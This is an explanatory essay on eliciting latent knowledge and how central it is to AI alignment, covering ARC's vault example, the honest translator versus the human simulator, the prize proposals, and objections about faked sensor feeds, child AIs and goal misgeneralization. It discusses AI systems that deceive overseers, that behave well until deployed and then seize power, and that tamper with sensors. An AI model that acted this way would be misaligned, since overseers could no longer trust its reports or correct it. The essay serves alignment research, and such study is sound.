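# How central is eliciting latent knowledge to AI alignment?

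## What eliciting latent knowledge means

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to get an AI to answer a question truthfully when it knows the answer but the people overseeing it cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because the AI has worked it out during its task but its ordinary output does not show it.

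The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, posed the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets it out at length. ARC called it "central to alignment" in a short announcement, *ARC's first technical report*.

### The vault

ARC explains the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and more actuators than a person could operate well, so its owners hand control to an AI. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a sequence of actions. People watch and rate the forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then picks the actions whose forecast video gets the highest rating from that model.

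This works while the plans are simple, but it becomes unreliable when the search finds plans that no human can follow. The owners then know only that the video ends with a diamond on its pedestal, which would also happen if a thief had left a fake or tampered with the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander's plain-language account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Alexander argues that the thief has not outwitted the AI, since the ratings reward the appearance of a safe diamond. A search for high ratings may therefore help the thief as readily as stop him.

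Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the truth, because it could not correctly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft unless its computation took the photograph into account. Anyone could also understand the missing fact, which is that the camera does not show what is in the room. If the owners could find out from the predictor whether the video is genuine, they could reject every plan for which it isn't, without learning how the trick worked.

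### Two reporters with the same score

ARC adds a reporter, an extra output stage that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers such questions in words. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. The owners might run the vault for a while with a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are easy to spot, and reward the reporter for matching the human answers. They would then hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when plans become too subtle for people to follow.

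Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. As a simplification, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, used to infer the likely values of unseen variables from the seen ones. The direct translator converts the values the predictor has already inferred into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space, while a human thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which human category it falls in. The human simulator does not use the predictor's records and works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video alone.

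T(x) is the translator's answer in scenario x, H(x) is the simulator's, and y(x) is the human labelers'. The owners have picked a training set D on which the labelers are always right. So for every x in D, T(x) = H(x) = y(x), and the two reporters earn the same score. Their answers differ only outside D, in the last row below.

| What happened | Can people tell from the video and actions? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
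|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Yes | No | No |
| Undetectable theft | No | No | Yes |

Human errors in the labels make the problem worse because the simulator reproduces them and the translator does not, so training actively favors the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this reasoning into theorems. They consider training methods that use only an agent's behavior and do not favor any agent over another if both perform optimally in training. If the evaluator's feedback is perfect throughout training but would be wrong somewhere outside it, such a method may produce an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator. If the evaluator errs during training in some learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up as the simulator. The title is stronger than the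 result for perfect feedback, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. That result also does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internals or favor some well-performing agents over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for preparing language models for stronger oversight than they met in training, uses the distinction between an honest agent and a simulator to explain how a model's answers can differ from what it represents internally.

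### What counts as a solution

ARC's problem statement begins with an ordinary model M and a loss function L, a measure of how badly M does its task. M might be the vault's predictor or any other system trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to lower its loss. A would-be solver must supply a modified model M⁺ and a way of training it that uses about as much computation as training M. M⁺ takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as M, after which it can also answer a question Q in natural language. Once trained, it has to satisfy these conditions:

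- M⁺ runs in about the same time as M.
- When nobody asks it anything, its loss L(M⁺) is close to L(M).
- When somebody asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer A′.

ARC limits time and loss because it wants developers to have no economic reason to prefer the original M over an honest model. A model that is simply mistaken about the diamond does not violate the condition on answers.

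Everything then hangs on the word "knows". Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition and do not expect to have one before the problem is solved. What they offer is a set of informal criteria for judging whether an alleged failure is a real one. In a convincing case the model answers A although A′ is right, and the following also hold:

- Q is plainly about something in the real world, call it Z, and A and A′ are very different answers.
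- Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. It would also answer Q correctly where people could judge the answer for themselves, if that lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the task, so that the best output would have been different had Z been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model owes its low loss to that tracking, on this particular input as well as in general.

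The case of the taped photograph easily meets the criteria. Whether the diamond is in the room is a clear question with two opposite answers, and the predictor gets the video right only because something in its computation registers the photograph. ARC treats the criteria as strong evidence of knowledge, not as necessary conditions for it, and human judgment settles doubtful cases. Relying on judgment is less of a problem than it might seem, because hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew in the failures ARC has described so far.

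Friedl and colleagues do give a definition. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal diagram with probabilities attached, and call an answer y to a question about a variable Y honest when those beliefs make no other value more probable: Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes) for every value ŷ. But the definition assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the mismatch between their descriptions that ARC concentrates on.

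### When the AI's concepts are not ours

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or a model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues treat it as a special case of ELK in which the predictor just does inference in a probabilistic model and the whole difficulty is matching that model to the human one. They acknowledge that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, were interested in ontology identification long before 2021.

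The standard example of a mismatch between an AI's categories and ours is an AI that represents atoms where people see solid objects. An AI might also forecast events from principles of sociology, without reference to what any individual believes or wants. ARC worries most about messier cases, in which a person would not recognize the AI's internal categories as categories at all. In 2021, ARC was unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty came from ontology identification, and put it at anywhere from 5% to 50%. It expected much of the rest to come from predictors that learn or search for solutions as they run.

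Narrow ELK covers only unambiguous questions that humans already understand, such as whether someone tampered with a camera. ARC illustrates this limit with an example about a man named Bob. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7, but tiny machines in his brain influenced his choice. An AI that attributes the 7 to chance still meets the standard, because people had no better explanation in mind. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and supplied the word, a solution to narrow ELK need not explain the machine, but it must not claim that Bob said Paris because he learned it in school, since that is false. ARC thinks there is a good chance that such limited answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely.

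### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers often divide their subject into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means having a training signal that would be safe for an AI to maximize. The vault's ratings fail this test, because a theft can get the top score if the picture still looks good. Inner alignment means having the trained AI pursue what the signal rewards, in deployment as well as in training. Even with a flawless signal, an AI could behave well until its developers deploy it and then seek power.

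ELK is most directly relevant to outer alignment, because people who could question the predictor could rate what happens in the room and not only what the camera shows. ARC thinks a full solution could complete a method for outer alignment and would probably help with inner alignment too.

### The builder-breaker game

ARC is looking for a worst-case solution, a training method that works however the AI thinks, with no plausible counterexample left. It searches by playing a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes how the world and the predictor might work. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that world, and the breaker names a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story contradicts itself or something known about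 the world. If the objection fails, ARC rejects the method, however unlikely the story.

As described above, training on easy questions fails because the reporter may learn to simulate a human. Suppose the builder then has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the results herself. She knows which of a hundred software flaws she exploited, but an observer may have thought of only three others, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get some labels wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches every label but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

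Perhaps training should penalize complexity to favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. But if the predictor is large enough and represents the world in terms of atoms, that mapping may be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised at least $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples published by then, but conceded that the situations in those counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it had a counterexample for each of the main families of ideas, which covered about 90% of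 the entries.

One prizewinning idea, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter to be continuous. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but the human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "safe", so a penalty on sudden jumps ought to catch it. ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the model's internal state but would greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answer would jump too.

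ARC argues that this problem contains much of the difficulty of aligning powerful AI and that researchers should work on it directly. Some critics say it leaves out the main danger, while others say it demands success in unrealistically bad cases, that it assumes an idealized predictor, or that ordinary experiments will solve it.

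## The case that it holds most of the difficulty of alignment

Someone who calls ELK "central" to alignment may mean that it is:

- sufficient, so that anyone who solved ELK could solve the rest of alignment with known methods;
- necessary, so that no safe path to very capable AI leaves ELK unsolved;
- a bottleneck, so that most of the remaining difficulty of alignment lies in ELK;
- representative, so that whatever solved ELK would carry over to other alignment problems.

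One of these can be true without the others. For example, every safe path might require solving ELK, but ELK might turn out to be easy, in which case it would be necessary but not a bottleneck. The Alignment Research Center did not say which sense it meant when it announced the problem. EleutherAI, another research group, is equally ambiguous when it writes that ELK seems to capture "a core difficulty in alignment".

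Christiano and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that ELK is a bottleneck, "a good candidate for a subproblem that is hiding all the 'real meat'" of alignment. They suggest that ELK may be enough only for outer alignment, and only if developers combine it with several other techniques that are still rough ideas. They hold that developers must either solve ELK or find a way around it. They also expect a solution to help with inner alignment, which would make ELK somewhat representative of the wider alignment problem.

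### Cakey

In Christiano's account of where ELK fits in, ARC hopes to train AI systems with a loss function that measures how much people like the actions a system proposes. If the raters knew everything the system knew, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Problems arise when the system knows facts about an action's consequences that the raters don't. ELK would give the raters those facts before they rate the action.

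That account does not explain how people should rate outcomes that are too complicated or too distant for them to judge, even with truthful answers to their questions. ARC's longer plan covers this, and is also meant to avoid training a dangerous AI along the way. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the plan with a deliberately silly example in which the most efficient way to produce an extremely intelligent AI is to train it to make delicious cakes. The AI, Cakey, gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate all its cakes 10 forever.

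ARC would like to have the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired without training an AI to maximize cake scores. The plan has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants make cakes as delicious as Cakey's.
2. Solve ELK for whatever model of the world those instructions rely on, so that people can use it to answer questions about things they care about, such as whether anyone has died.
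3. Write a procedure that the assisted person can follow to score predicted futures, using the world model and its translation into human terms.
4. Train a reward model to imitate those scores, and use it to train a new AI.

The search for instructions combines two techniques. Imitative generalization looks through possible changes to a person's picture of the world and keeps the one that lets the person make the best predictions. Amplification gives the person AI assistants that take on smaller pieces of the task. The search produces the knowledge that Cakey would have had, in a form a person can apply, without Cakey ever existing.

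But a person may be able to apply the instructions without understanding them. The best instructions might be "run this physics simulation", and the simulation might contain nothing that a person would recognize as a human being. In Bayes net terms, the network that predicts best may contain none of the familiar nodes, such as "diamond" and "robber". The person could then make superb cakes but be unable to tell whether a plan leaves anybody alive, which is the gap ELK has to fill.

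Christiano came to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge because he worried that gradient descent would produce a competent agent with goals of its own. He turned to imitative generalization as a way to learn what such an agent knows without creating the agent. The most obvious core difficulty of that approach was matching the agent's concepts to human ones.

After exploring many of the more obvious hard cases, ARC concluded that ELK contains much of the difficulty of the entire plan. It reached this view partly by assuming that other techniques succeed. Christiano had worked on the obstacles to amplification and to debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if both techniques worked as hoped.

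But ARC also describes imitative generalization as more speculative than amplification or debate, and as more likely to run into important difficulties. For example, putting knowledge into a form that a person can use may take more computation than training an AI that uses it directly. Anyone who judges ELK to be the hardest step is therefore comparing it with steps that nobody has carried out, and only within one particular plan. Researchers who don't plan to use imitative generalization can reject most of the Cakey story, though they still face the problem in Christiano's short account if they rely on human ratings.

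### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on narrow ELK because they think mundane facts would be enough for the person scoring futures. The plan would be much harder if that person needed the AI to explain every strange thing in those futures. They compare securing a good future to guarding the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

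Whether people are safe also has a clear answer as long as things are going well. Once it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. Overseers could reject any future for which the answer is not clearly yes, so they would not need the AI to be right about borderline cases.

They would need to know why people in a predicted future look safe. In the ordinary story, the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. ARC lists other histories that would produce the same video. The camera might be pointed at a moving picture, or at machines built to look like people. The people might be actors playing happy citizens, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In each of these cases, somebody has to work to make people look safe. A moving picture, for example, could show almost anything,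 so it will show people going about their business only if someone makes sure it does. As in the example of Bob, the AI only has to avoid claiming the ordinary story is true.

This approach can also handle some vague concepts. Suppose someone asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be ambiguous whether the resulting arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, and ARC does not expect ELK to settle that. The overseers can instead ask where the object came from. They may want it to have come from a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to an unambiguous strawberry plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. ARC hopes to check in a similar way that human reflection is working correctly, by following it forward from people as they are now.

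One objection is that no single state counts as knowing all the facts about a future. People might reach different verdicts depending on which facts they hear first and how someone presents them. Narrow ELK avoids part of this difficulty because it never requires the AI to say how good an outcome is. The order in which people learn things should not change whether the diamond is in the room, but it could well change the score a person gives to a future, and ARC needs those scores too.

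### Scoring one day at a time

ARC proposes a version of indirect normativity for the scores. It defines good outcomes through a process, such as what people would conclude after long reflection, without first writing down what is good. The obvious alternative, asking the AI how good an action's consequences are, goes far beyond narrow ELK. Some of the answers, such as whether an alien form of life might have moral value, would also depend on concepts that nobody has yet.

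Christiano and colleagues break the judgment into small pieces. Suppose an AI, M, is deciding whether to lock a door tonight. It considers many possible worlds, most of which contain people the owner could delegate her decisions to. The natural candidates are versions of herself tomorrow. She uses ELK to ask what happens to each of them over the next 24 hours. If the version behind the locked door has eaten and the other has missed a meal, she would rather delegate to the first. She does not try to work out the long-run effects of her choice.

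The construction then repeats this step. Let P be the set of possible people whom M considers, and let u_h(p) be how much person h would like to delegate to person p, judging by what has happened to p. If H₀ is the owner today, the later delegates are

H_{t+1} = the person p in P with the highest u_{H_t}(p), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Only H₀ can answer M's questions directly. M has to predict what H₁ and everyone after would say. After many such steps, M takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like most. Each delegate makes only a local comparison, but later delegates have had more time to learn, so they can form opinions about matters the owner does not understand today.

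This version assumes that M knows exactly what each action leads to. In an uncertain world, each delegate would choose among probability distributions over people, and M would have to combine the preferences of everyone who might turn out to be the delegate. ARC says this is not straightforward but believes the questions it raises have answers.

ARC argues that M needs to know very little about future people to predict their opinions, even if they are far removed from the present. Whatever they turn out to want, they will be unhappy to find themselves without power. M can therefore keep people safe, acquire influence that would be useful for many purposes, and wait for instructions. An AI with goals of its own would have to reason similarly, since it would be gathering resources for later copies of itself to use. An aligned AI would also have to understand what people today mean by being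 safe and how they want to develop.

ARC states several assumptions behind the scheme:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI pursues complex plans to gain influence.
- People accept a future in which AI systems provide the basics and mostly wait for humans to work out what is good.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
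- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

The assumption about safety matters most if AIs compete, because an AI that kept the people it serves safe would be at a disadvantage if neglecting them let other AIs gain influence much faster. The assumption that people are reasonable could fail if small errors build up over many delegations. ARC replies that human life already works this way, because the choices people make today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair reply for ordinary human errors, but it is less reassuring if someone is trying to cause the errors.

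ARC considers a case in which someone who wants more paperclips in the world very carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Nothing in between looks wrong to her, and narrow ELK may not reveal the manipulation. ARC proposes comparing her with possible versions of herself who saw other advertisements. She had no strong preference beforehand about which one to watch, and almost all of those versions think a future full of paperclips is bad. If the AI takes into account all the worlds that looked equally good to her beforehand, her unusual judgment in this one counts for little.

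ARC points out that the comparison can also go wrong. Suppose people slowly go mad in any atmosphere that differs slightly from the normal one. Most of the atmospheres an AI could consider would then lead to madness, and the comparison would make the sane outcome look like the exception. ARC would allow an argument to override the average, such as that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. Somebody or something would then have to judge which arguments are good enough, but the chain of delegation was supposed to postpone such judgments.

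An AI might also find it easier to make future people content than to serve them well. ARC would have people in one possible world evaluate another, so that an AI gains nothing by manipulating the people in the world being evaluated. But the evaluators may not share those people's preferences, and they may favor whichever future they believe is their own.

Defending against manipulation also requires the AI to work out what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that such counterfactual questions will remain an open problem for indirect normativity even after someone solves narrow ELK. By their account, narrow ELK may therefore not be enough even for outer alignment.

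ARC has done little since to settle the matter. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher speaking for himself still found a local version of indirect normativity the most plausible, in which the AI helps a user stay safe and learn about the world, and defers to the user's future self on hard questions. He also described the choice of what to align AI to as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expected it to be years before ARC could test its ideas about it. With so little work on how to score futures, it is hard to say whether that step is easier than ELK.

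### Whether the same techniques would stop deceptive models

Even perfect scores would not solve inner alignment, because the new AI in the last step of the Cakey plan could be deceptively aligned, behaving well only until it is deployed. Christiano and colleagues believe the techniques required for ELK would likely apply directly to this problem.

Their reason is that the two problems have the same form. Training has to pick an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss, L(honest) = L(dishonest). Developers therefore need to add a regularizer R, a penalty that depends on how a model works and not just on its answers, with R(honest) < R(dishonest). Training that minimizes L + R then selects the honest model.

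How much a solution to ELK would help against deceptive agents depends on which regularizer works. One that ARC considered penalizes a reporter for using values that the predictor computes late. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond. A human simulator also needs the rest of the video, in case it contains a clue that a viewer would notice, such as a tear in the fake screen. ARC found a counterexample to this penalty, but even a version that worked might be of little use against deceptive agents, because it relies on the particular arrangement of a predictor and a reporter. A penalty on total computation might transfer better, since a deceptive agent may have to do extra work to figure out whether it is still in training.

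*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post on an alignment forum, gives a further reason to doubt that the solution would carry over. It describes the human simulator as a reporter that works out answers for itself, much as a person would, and is not necessarily trying to please people. It fails on hard questions because it doesn't look up the answers in the predictor and can't work them out alone. On this view, ELK is about giving the reporter the right structure, while deceptive alignment is about an AI's objectives. A training method could therefore give a reporter the right structure without changing an agent's objectives.

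ARC's second suggestion for deceptive agents is to use imitative generalization to learn what an agent knows instead of training the agent. This would avoid the question of which regularizers transfer, but it depends on the most speculative part of the Cakey plan.

Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) brings the two problems closer together. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. When the diamond appears on camera in a new case, the overseers ask whether it does so for the normal reason or a different one. A researcher writing for ARC in 2026 thinks that such a test, if it worked, would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. That supports the view that ELK is representative. He adds that nobody has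 managed to state the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

### Easy or avoidable

Christiano and colleagues argue that eliciting latent knowledge is necessary, starting from what optimists already seem to believe. They argue that humanity would be in very bad shape if intelligent AI systems made many important decisions without telling anyone basic facts about the consequences. People who expect alignment to work out must think this will not happen, and Christiano and colleagues find that these optimists implicitly hold one of two beliefs.

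Some believe that ELK will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. An AI that learns to answer easy questions honestly may also answer hard ones honestly. Researchers may also find another method that works in practice, such as reading a model's knowledge from its internals.

Others believe that ELK will eventually be a problem for superintelligent AI but that developers can avoid it for long enough. Developers would train only weaker systems, with methods that break tasks into pieces people can understand. Those systems could then help make the world more stable, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.

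ARC had not spoken to anyone who both thought ELK would be a real problem in practice and didn't mind if it was never solved. To show how strange that position would be, ARC describes AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People would have to trust the AIs without being able to find out whether the factory was making tiny drones to kill them all.

This is a good argument that developers need some answer to the problem of hidden knowledge. It does not show that they need a solution to ELK, because some people plan to avoid the problem rather than solve it. ARC allows for this when it says that people must "deal with or avoid" the risk. The argument also concerns only optimists. A pessimist who expects catastrophe from some other cause can agree that ELK is a real problem and still deny that solving it would help much.

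Developers could also decline to build AI systems that choose plans by their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. ARC finds this option unsatisfying because such systems may be very effective. That could create strong incentives to build them, and someone may deploy them despite the danger. The claim that ELK is necessary therefore depends partly on a prediction about how companies and governments will behave.

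ARC argues that work on ELK is useful even if ELK turns out to be easy or avoidable. If it is easy, researchers could use a list of ways training could fail to decide what to measure in order to be sure. If developers try to avoid ELK by breaking tasks into pieces, they could use the same work to identify when it is unsafe to train an AI on a piece by its results alone. Both benefits would remain even if ELK were only a small part of the difficulty of alignment.

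### What ARC leaves out

Alongside the remark about the "real meat", Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ELK feels like a narrow slice of alignment. They list subjects that many theorists work on and that they do not address:

- the complexity or incoherence of human values;
- the incentives of powerful optimizers;
- what "agency" means, and "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction;
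- milder forms of optimization, and the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once an AI optimizes for it;
- how to design a philosophically competent reasoner;
- counterfactuals and decision theory;
- how to define honesty, or what it means to really understand what a model is doing.

ARC expects some of these problems to come up again in the course of solving ELK. It would rather work on them then, because it thinks a problem is much easier to solve, or even to state, when a concrete situation calls for a solution. This is a sensible argument for starting with ELK, but a researcher could accept it and still believe that most of the difficulty of alignment lies elsewhere.

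Some of the excluded subjects reappear in ARC's own plan, outside ELK. The plan's defense against manipulation needs counterfactuals. Its scoring procedure avoids a theory of human values by deferring to future people, but it works only if their reflection goes well. These problems arise in turning truthful answers into a safe objective, so if they turn out to be the hard parts, they will count against the claim that ELK is the bottleneck.

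The claim also depends on what "ELK" covers. ARC's formal statement includes predictors that learn as they run, for instance by training a smaller model of their own. That inner model may have latent knowledge too, so the reporter would need an inner reporter to extract it, and ordinary training might again favor one that outputs what people expect to hear. ARC acknowledged that solving a problem stated this broadly would likely require resolving many other difficulties. So ELK may contain much of the difficulty of alignment partly because ARC defined it broadly, and solving only ontology identification might leave most of that difficulty unresolved.

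## Whether a complete solution would make AI safe

Even if someone solves ELK, a model may lack information its overseers need, and it may act badly on facts it reports truthfully.

### Plans that the translator might not expose

In February 2022 Adam Shimi, working with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, described two kinds of plan for the vault that even a perfect direct translator might not expose. In one, which they called "going into the matrix", the AI replaces the data reaching every sensor with what the sensors would have recorded if the AI had done nothing, and the sensors can't detect the change. After that, the plan can include anything, even stealing the diamond, as long as it never restores the real feed.

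The predictor only has to forecast the camera's picture. Once it predicts that the real room will never appear on camera again, the position of the real diamond makes no difference to its forecasts. It could save computation by dropping the real diamond and using the same variable for the simulated one, which behaves just as a diamond in an undisturbed vault would. When asked "Is the diamond in the vault?", the translator would then look up the only diamond in the predictor's model and answer "yes", even if the plan goes on to steal the real one.

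This is probably not a failure of ELK by ARC's criteria. Nothing in the predictor's computation tracks the real diamond any more, so the predictor doesn't know where it is, even though the plan contains the information needed to work it out. The predictor knows that the feed is fake, because its shortcut is safe only if the feed stays fake. If the owners ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, the translator outputs "yes" and they can reject the plan. ARC always meant the owners to ask that question, so the matrix is a small problem by itself.

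A plan that builds a second AI is harder to catch. The predictor can't forecast what this "child AI" will do, because the child is strictly smarter. It can still forecast that the camera will keep showing an undisturbed vault, just as an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict Carlsen's next move but can predict the result. A predictor that saves computation wherever it can would stop modeling the vault once the child exists, and would never work out whether the child tampers with the sensors. The translator would then say that the diamond is in the vault, wherever the child has actually put it, and may also say that nobody has tampered with anything.

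To catch this plan, the owners would need to ask something like "Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors?" The predictor should know the answer, because it had to work out what the child might do to be sure of the picture. Shimi was worried by the pattern in which the owners needed a question about the sensors to back up their question about the diamond, and then a question about other AIs to back up the one about the sensors. Nobody has shown that the list of questions ends there. He did not think predictors of this kind were especially likely, but they would be efficient and accurate, so a worst-case analysis can't dismiss them.

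One reply is that an AI can't exploit what it doesn't know. If the vault's AI doesn't know where the diamond is, it can't use that information to betray its owners. The owners' AI built the child, and the owners could have required that AI to use the same safety methods on anything it builds.

This reply assumes that a single system does both the predicting and the planning. In ARC's vault example, a search procedure proposes the actions and the predictor only forecasts their results. If the planner is a capable model, it has information the predictor lacks about how and why it chose a sequence of actions, because the predictor receives only the sequence. Plagiarism is similarly easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished essay. A planner could choose a plan whose harm the predictor doesn't detect, and a truthful reporter attached to the predictor would not reveal that harm.

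Developers could avoid this by making the predictor, the planner and the reporter three small output stages of one large network. Nearly all the planner's knowledge would then be in the shared part, where the reporter can read it. They could also give the reporter the planner's weights and activity. Shimi accepted that his examples would not apply to such a system. He concluded that they show how hard ELK is when developers have no access to the planner, and pointed out that ARC had not listed such access as a requirement.

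A planner that just tries out action sequences has no private knowledge, but it can still do harm. If a plan that builds a child AI gets the same rating as an honest plan, the search won't favor the honest one.

### From truthful answers to a trained agent

Sam Marks, who proposed the continuity penalty, made an optimistic case for ELK in April 2022. Early ideas for alignment often had an AI learn human values and then used the result as an agent's utility function, the rule by which the agent scores outcomes. Marks pointed out that such an agent would contain human values twice, once as its utility function and once in its model of the world, because it has to understand people to predict them.

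The copy in the world model also seems easier to produce. Developers can train a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happens. It is much harder to devise a utility function flexible enough to express human values and then fit it to data. Marks therefore considered a plan with three steps:

1. Elicit the predictor's latent knowledge of what humans really want.
2. Turn that knowledge into a utility function.
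3. Use the utility function to train an agent by reinforcement learning.

Marks argued that anyone very optimistic about ELK should feel good about this plan, and so be optimistic about outer alignment. He did not expect the plan to work as written, because Step 1 means extracting something as complex and vaguely bounded as "human values", and he thought eliciting arbitrary knowledge of this kind was probably impossible.

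Step 1 also assumes that a good predictor must contain a model of human values. That would be false if people have no stable values and act on short-term rules of thumb, or if their values depend on details of the brain that a predictor of behavior never needs to learn.

Because ARC asks for less in step 1, it has more to do in step 2, where it has to use indirect normativity to build a utility function out of narrow answers. Marks described narrow ELK as a stopgap that might keep people safe until they solve alignment some other way. He still thought progress on either step would bring the full plan closer.

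Commenters objected to step 3. Marks first answered that a utility function taken from a world model should keep working in unfamiliar situations as long as the world model does. The commenters granted this but worried that an agent trained on a flawless reward may still learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in training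 the agent could earn the same reward by going right as by seeking the coin.

They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little of the intended reward R and acts as though it were maximizing a different reward R′. In CoinRun, R and R′ favor the same behavior on every training level, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question.

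The goal the agent learns depends on what its design and training method make easy to learn. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favored color over shape.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did far better when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

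This is encouraging for video games, because a developer can put the coin anywhere. To tell a loyal agent from one that is waiting for a chance to seize power, she would need situations in which the agent believes it has that chance, and letting it try in the real world would be too dangerous. Truthful answers would help her judge how the agent behaved in those situations, but she would still have to create them.

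Marks accepted the objection and asked whether developers could simply keep training the agent after deployment. Continued training would correct many errors, but a deceptively aligned agent could take over before its scores showed anything wrong.

Developers could also attach a reporter to the agent itself, since ARC's formal statement allows M to be any trained system, and ask what will happen if they deploy the agent. This would expose an agent that has already planned a coup. But Christiano and colleagues designed their questions to be about the outside world, not about what an AI is trying to do. The CoinRun agent had presumably never worked out that it would run past a coin in the middle of a level, so a reporter would have had no such knowledge to translate. An agent might also seize power when it meets an opportunity it never considered in training, and until then it would have no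 plan to report.

### Understanding happiness without caring about it

An AI may understand what people want and tell them everything it knows, yet not care whether they get what they want. A thought experiment from a debate about how to specify human values illustrates this. Suppose you talk with an alien about happiness until you both mean exactly the same thing by the word. The alien could then honestly answer your questions about what makes people happy and still not care at all whether anyone is happy.

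The same debate produced several aliens who could all understand human values but who differ in what it takes to make them act on those values:

- One obeys any command it understands.
- Another has to be conditioned with rewards.
- Another would need brain surgery.
- Another would need thousands of years of selective breeding.

How much of alignment remains after ELK depends on which of these aliens an advanced AI resembles.

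Others replied that whether you use commands, rewards or surgery, you still have to specify what you want precisely enough that the alien can't satisfy you with something else. For example, suppose an AI wants a person to press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion generator for her. The AI may know exactly what she means and still give her a design with side effects that she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

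ELK would help here because she could ask about side effects before pressing the button. Her presses would become a better signal of what she wants, but the AI would still care only about the button. The people who stressed specification agreed that getting an AI to adopt a correctly specified goal is a separate task.

### Knowledge outside any single model

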